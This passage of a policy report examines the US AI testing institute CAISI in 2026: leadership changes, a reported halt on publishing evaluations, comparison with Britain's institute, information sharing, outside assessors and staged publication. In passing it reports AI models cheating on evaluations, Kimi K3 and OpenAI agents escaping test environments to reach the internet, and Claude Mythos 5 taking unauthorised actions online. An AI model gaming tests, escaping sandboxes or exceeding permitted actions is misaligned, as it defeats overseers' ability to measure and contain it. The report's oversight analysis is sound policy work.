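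SB 53 contains a way to avoid that choice. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's own reporting rules if its standards are at least as strict and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version then has to send only the federal report, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The institute, which cannot compel anyone, could therefore write voluntary guidance on reporting incidents, and California could make it binding on every developer that chose to use it. A federal office would then receive the reports without waiting for Congress to act, but only while California's law remains in force.

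## Whom should the evaluator answer to, and how much should it publish?

A developer deciding whether to send the institute a worrying report will want to know who else can read it and who directs the institute. In 2026 that became hard to establish. The table separates what is on the public record from what journalists have only from unnamed sources.

| 2026 | On the public record | Only from unnamed people |
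|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall became director after the Commerce Department changed its mind about Collin Burns | The White House forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic; Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute |
| June | The White House neither confirmed nor denied a halt to publication | Officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on leading models |
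| July | Fall resigned, and the director of NIST became acting head | Nothing further |
| October | The institute still had no permanent director | The White House planned to move three of its senior officials there |
| November | There was still no permanent director | Officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office |

### Three directors in three months

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that Commerce had picked Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to choose someone else.

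The Washington Post's sources gave a harsher account, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said Burns started work on a Monday, and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. This account is compatible with the other one, since Commerce did not explain why it changed direction. It also fits the timing, because the administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

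It was reasonable to hesitate over Burns, because Anthropic, his former employer, had announced Mythos two weeks earlier, and he would have had to judge the company's most sensitive product. But an agency can handle such a conflict by recusing the official from decisions about that company. Barring people who have worked at a frontier developer would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

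Fall left after three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July, and the department told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting director. It gave no reason for Fall's departure. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. The evidence of White House pressure is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

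### Who gives the orders?

Formally, the institute is part of NIST, which is part of Commerce. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a second chain of command. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the institute. A White House official said three senior people from the institute would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

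Four weeks later, an Associated Press story on ABC News cited two former officials who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This supports the earlier account but does not confirm that anyone had moved. An informal arrangement is harder for outsiders to check than a transfer because it may leave no public order naming who is responsible.

*White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 November that Cairncross, one of the two managers, had been fired. *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'* (Combs, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him. Neither report connects the dismissal to the institute. But if the October account is right, the institute's staff had gained a White House manager and lost him within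 weeks, while still waiting for a director of their own.

In October, President Trump had also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. A developer with a dangerous test result could reasonably wonder whether final authority lay with Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Clayton or the NSA's director, who decides which models are covered.

### What stopped and what continued

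On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, Cairncross was one of those officials. They were reportedly concerned that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would go on testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

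A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal's sources said some officials disagreed with the new arrangement because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI nevertheless published a long report five weeks later. It finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the testers updated it on 12 August. Either the order was narrower than "stop publishing" suggests, or officials made exceptions.

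*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) offers a clue by describing the order as covering reports on the capabilities of *leading* AI models. GLM-5.2 was behind the best American models, and anyone with enough hardware could download and test it, so there was little to keep secret.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the full GLM-5.2 report, CAISI published scores for named American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had first alarmed officials. The main text of the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave averages for the best American models without naming them. Perhaps officials allowed reports to include American scores for comparison with Chinese models, but did not allow reports about the American models themselves. Nobody has published the order, so its terms are unknown.

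In November, the Associated Press wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That description fits the autumn better than the summer. In late November, NIST's page for the institute still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 as its news. The DualChem chemistry test came out in October, but the institute's partner, Scale AI, published it. An office that had lost staff and two directors might have published less anyway, so the June order may explain only part of the decline.

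The order also had a limited effect on publication, because CAISI had never published most of its work. Its last full public report on an unreleased American model, on o1, came out in December 2024. The halt mattered mostly because it made CAISI less likely to resume such reports.

#### Objections from Congress

In his *CAISI Letter* to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Budd, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed and that hostile states might steal or sabotage American technology. He still asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that published evaluations help other researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

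Khanna raised a more specific gap, citing a report that CAISI had left findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points out of its latest evaluations. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for both and publish the results "as appropriate". Its summary of the GLM-5.2 results covers the model's abilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship. The omission is less surprising in the Kimi K3 assessment, which was quick and limited to hacking. Fear of helping attackers can't explain the gap, because a list of political questions that a Chinese model dodges wouldn't help a hacker.

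Khanna also asked why the government had removed a web page about CAISI's agreements with developers, and gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Commerce took down a section describing the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft in May, without explanation.

### A framework that only companies have read

The largest developers had seen the August testing framework in draft, but the public and most smaller developers had to rely on leaks.

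The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about it. On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* the allegation that the secrecy could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI models. No public evidence shows that either has happened, but the complaint is that outsiders could not find out if it had.

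The case seemed close to resolution that month, when the government reached an agreement with the group. But in early November, the National Cyber Director's office wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified information, confidential business information and some internal deliberations. Parts of the framework could fall under any of these exemptions, most clearly the classified hacking benchmark. The location of the computers that hold an unreleased model should also stay secret.

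An attacker seems to have much less to gain from learning how long a review may take, which official decides, or what happens to a company that declines. These rules affect when a product can go on sale, and the largest companies already know them. Keeping them from everyone else gives those companies an advantage and does little for security. The White House could publish an edited version without the benchmark and storage arrangements.

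### What secrecy protects

A test report can help the people it is meant to guard against, most obviously by revealing the prompts that got dangerous answers out of a model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, added that a leaked result can direct a rival or a criminal towards an approach they had not thought promising, and that an official estimate of what a model could do for an attacker may give someone a reason to steal the model.

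Both dangers are greatest before release. If the government announced that a particular unreleased model was far better than any other at hacking into power stations, foreign spies would know which company's weights to steal.

Secrecy also helps the institute get access to models. Its agreements are voluntary, and a company that expects an unflattering report may hand over its model later or with fewer permissions. OpenAI let British and American testers look for weaknesses in unreleased safeguards, which it might not have done if every failed safeguard had been reported in the news.

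These arguments are weaker once a model is on sale. Anthropic published detailed figures on Mythos Preview's ability to turn browser flaws into attacks, and Britain's institute has published results on several American models. Attackers can read both, so withholding a broad American assessment of the same models hides little from them. It also deprives Americans of a second opinion on a company's claims about its own product.

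#### What readers can catch

In their report on o1, the American and British institutes published the standard error along with the score, so readers could see that o1's lead over older models might be due to chance. A company that learns only that its model is above a secret threshold can't tell whether the model exceeded it by one task or by thirty, or whether the grader made a mistake.

Such mistakes happen. When staff found that models had cheated on the institute's tests, they published the cases so that other testers could check for the same problems. Under the 2026 order, a mistake in the NSA's benchmark could lead to restrictions on a product, and fewer people would be able to spot the error.

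Outsiders can also find behaviour that the official tests did not cover. Khanna's letter cites security researchers who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The official assessment three weeks earlier was about the model's hacking ability. Independent researchers could study the escape because they had access to the model. For an unreleased American model, a published government report may be the only evidence outsiders get.

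### What closeness to the White House might buy

The White House official who described the October plan said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to AI policymakers. The events of June support that view. Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models without a formal review by other agencies, although the institute was well suited to measure the jailbreak in dispute. If its director had taken part in the discussions, officials might have had an independent assessment before customers lost access.

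Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection could also give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence would help a small office that other agencies can ignore, but the money is less certain because Congress has to appropriate it.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could change the findings or that officials could tone them down to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration had already undermined trust in its oversight of AI by weakening agencies and being susceptible to outside interests. Even if every test were honest, the administration's dispute with Anthropic would make a poor result for the company from an office managed in the White House look like revenge. A good result for a friendlier company would look like a favour, and both companies would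 have reason to doubt the measurement.

Leaving the institute in Commerce would not make it independent, because Lutnick is a political appointee too and signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline. It matters more whether the institute advises the White House or takes orders from it about what to find or publish. H.R. 9363, the House bill on the institute, would give the director direct access to the White House without moving anyone there, which would provide most of the benefit of closeness. The bill would do less to protect the institute from pressure, since a director with that access can still lose the job within a week.

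### How the British institute differs

Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison, because it tests many of the same models as its American counterpart and often works with it. The British institute is more open, but not because it is legally independent or can demand models. It is part of a government department, has no regulatory powers and depends on voluntary access.

UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. Transformer describes it as its government's main office for frontier AI, whereas CAISI has had to compete with the NSA, the Treasury and the White House. UK AISI has also kept publishing. In July 2026, while the American halt was reportedly in force, it released results on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested narrow skills at four levels of difficulty and whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. CAISI had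 tested both models too, so readers could compare two official evaluations.

The British institute also publishes findings that are awkward for American companies, such as its August report on Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions online. That report embarrassed the testers too, because they had given the model internet access.

Such openness is notable because the British institute has worked closely with developers, including in a long collaboration with OpenAI on safeguards. Its example weakens the claim that a tester must choose between access and publication, though it can't show how many unfavourable results the institute agreed to leave out.

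British testers also depend on Washington. When Lutnick restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, his letter covered every foreign national, which presumably included British government staff. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone, so whether the letter applied to British staff may never have mattered in practice. But a US cabinet secretary can cut off British access to an American model within hours, and the British institute would then have to rely on whatever American officials chose to share.

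### What the institutes tell each other

Several governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in late 2024, and the United States led its first meeting. The members agreed to share research, technical tools, results from their own evaluations and ways of interpreting tests "as appropriate", which leaves each institute to decide what to pass on.

Thurnherr proposed a method for deciding what the institute should share. An official first identifies information that would be useful to share, then asks whether it contains company secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share it. A clear danger is a reason to hold it back, and uncertain cases need individual decisions. She sorted common kinds of information into three groups.

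| Group | Examples | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, forecasts of abilities, detailed test methods, evaluation results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, detailed reports of break-ins at developers | Withhold from the network, but consider sharing with one trusted ally |

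The exception for a trusted ally fits how Britain and the United States have worked together. They jointly tested o1 before its release and combined their work on Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Sharing the o1 results with the whole network would have meant more people who could leak them, including some in countries with competing developers.

She also gave practical reasons for sharing. Similar standards save developers from having to meet different demands in every country and make it harder for a company to move to wherever the tests are easiest. Smaller institutes that receive good tools can contribute their own findings. But she warned that if every institute uses the same test, they will all miss any danger it fails to detect, so some duplicated work is valuable.

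Thurnherr's scheme would have put a detailed report on the 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents in the most restricted group, because it could show thieves how to get into a developer's systems. But she also allowed for less detailed versions. A two-sentence notice could have said, without identifying the flaw, that agents had reached the internet through a package server. Every institute running hacking tests would then have known to examine its own logs. Agreed definitions would also have helped, because California, New York and the European Union now define a reportable incident differently.

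The American side of this exchange has become harder to predict. Thurnherr wrote before both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Since June 2025, the American institute has had instructions to resist foreign rules that burden American technology and to secure US dominance of international standards. A partner that receives a proposed testing standard from the US may now wonder whether it reflects the best science or a trade interest. Publishing the evidence behind the standard would be the easiest way to address that doubt.

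Thurnherr expected her advice to need frequent revision. In particular, an institute would have less need to protect companies' goodwill if the law let it demand information. The European Commission now has that power, but neither the British nor the American institute does.

### Outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed a way to check secret work without making it public. She objects that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no qualified outsider can catch the error.

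She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work almost entirely for the government but are not part of it. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

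Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme under which agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. Her version avoids one weakness of FedRAMP, which is that cloud companies normally pay their own assessors.

The plan protects against pressure from industry better than against pressure from government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose and pay the reviewer of its own agency. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. These relationships do help with speed, but they also give a centre a reason not to tell a major customer that its benchmark is wrong. Anthropic, for example, is in a feud with the Defense Department and would hardly regard an assessor chosen by the department as neutral.

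A second sponsor would reduce this weakness. Many of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and ten of them joined the institute's TRAINS Taskforce. An Energy laboratory could review a sample of the NSA's decisions each year, especially those a developer disputes. Its staff would still work for the government, but for a different secretary with less at stake in the original decision.

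An assessor who started after the NSA had finished could also use up much of the government's 30 days with a model. It would make more sense to review the benchmark in advance and then check individual results only when the score is close to the threshold or the developer objects.

#### Published criteria for trusted partners

Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. For example, a company might qualify because hospitals in many states depend on its software, and because it can keep the model secure and fix the flaws it finds.

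A public list of criteria would make favouritism visible. If a large water utility met every condition and was refused while a politically connected firm was accepted, the utility could point to the published criteria. The list would also help organisations that don't know anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI. Such organisations were largely absent from the first group given access to Mythos.

The government would not have to publish every partner's name. A hacker who cannot break into a developer might try a partner with weaker security, so a complete list could help hackers choose targets. Officials could publish how many partners came from each sector and let an outside assessor check the individual choices. This would leave some room for abuse, but much less than having no criteria.

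### Publishing in stages

Outside assessors would improve the government's decisions, but they would tell the public nothing if their reports stayed secret too. Tiered publication would address that by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Suppose the institute finds that an unreleased model can help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. It could divide the report in this way:

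- officials and the developer get everything at once, with the prompts and methods kept on secure computers;
- cleared assessors and a few trusted foreign testers get enough to check the result;
- the public gets a short summary when the model goes on sale, giving the subjects tested, the time available, the general level of risk and whether the developer changed anything;
- more detail follows once the safeguards have improved or models that anyone can download have the same ability.

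The last two steps need deadlines, because otherwise they will tend to be put off indefinitely. An official who wanted to withhold a summary after release would have to give a reason and set a new date. The institute could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the first day, as Anthropic did for unfixed flaws, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had changed the report.

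A regular publication schedule would make interference easier to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its employment reports in advance, so officials couldn't withhold one without people noticing. A schedule can't protect the person in charge, however. Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

Summaries can hurt developers, because journalists will turn a phrase such as "moderate biological risk" into a headline. The institute could limit the damage by using the same scale for every company and giving each developer a few days to correct factual errors. Developers should not be able to veto publication, because the public would then see mostly good results, and readers would learn more from the absence of a summary than from a published one.

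#### Reports to Congress

Some findings will be too dangerous for any useful public summary. Congress can still examine them, since its intelligence committees routinely handle classified material. A required report would also be stronger than the letters members sent in 2026. Budd could only make a request, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could set a deadline but not enforce it.

The most useful report might contain few technical details. Each year the institute could tell Congress how many models it had tested, how long it had each one, how often it found a serious danger, and how many times officials asked a company to delay or restrict a release. Even members who don't understand hacking benchmarks could notice if the government held one company's models for 30 days and its rival's for three.

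The outside assessors should be able to add their own comments to the report, because a report that only the institute's managers could edit would have the same weakness as the institute itself. Congress would also have to read the report and act on it. Classified briefings can make public oversight harder, because members who learn about a problem in a briefing may not be free to discuss it.

For that reason, the law should require a public version with at least the numbers, and also a public list of decisions to withhold a report. Each entry would give the date, the general reason and the office that made the decision. Under such a rule, the White House could still have halted publication in June 2026, but Budd could have learned about it from the list instead of from a newspaper's unnamed sources.
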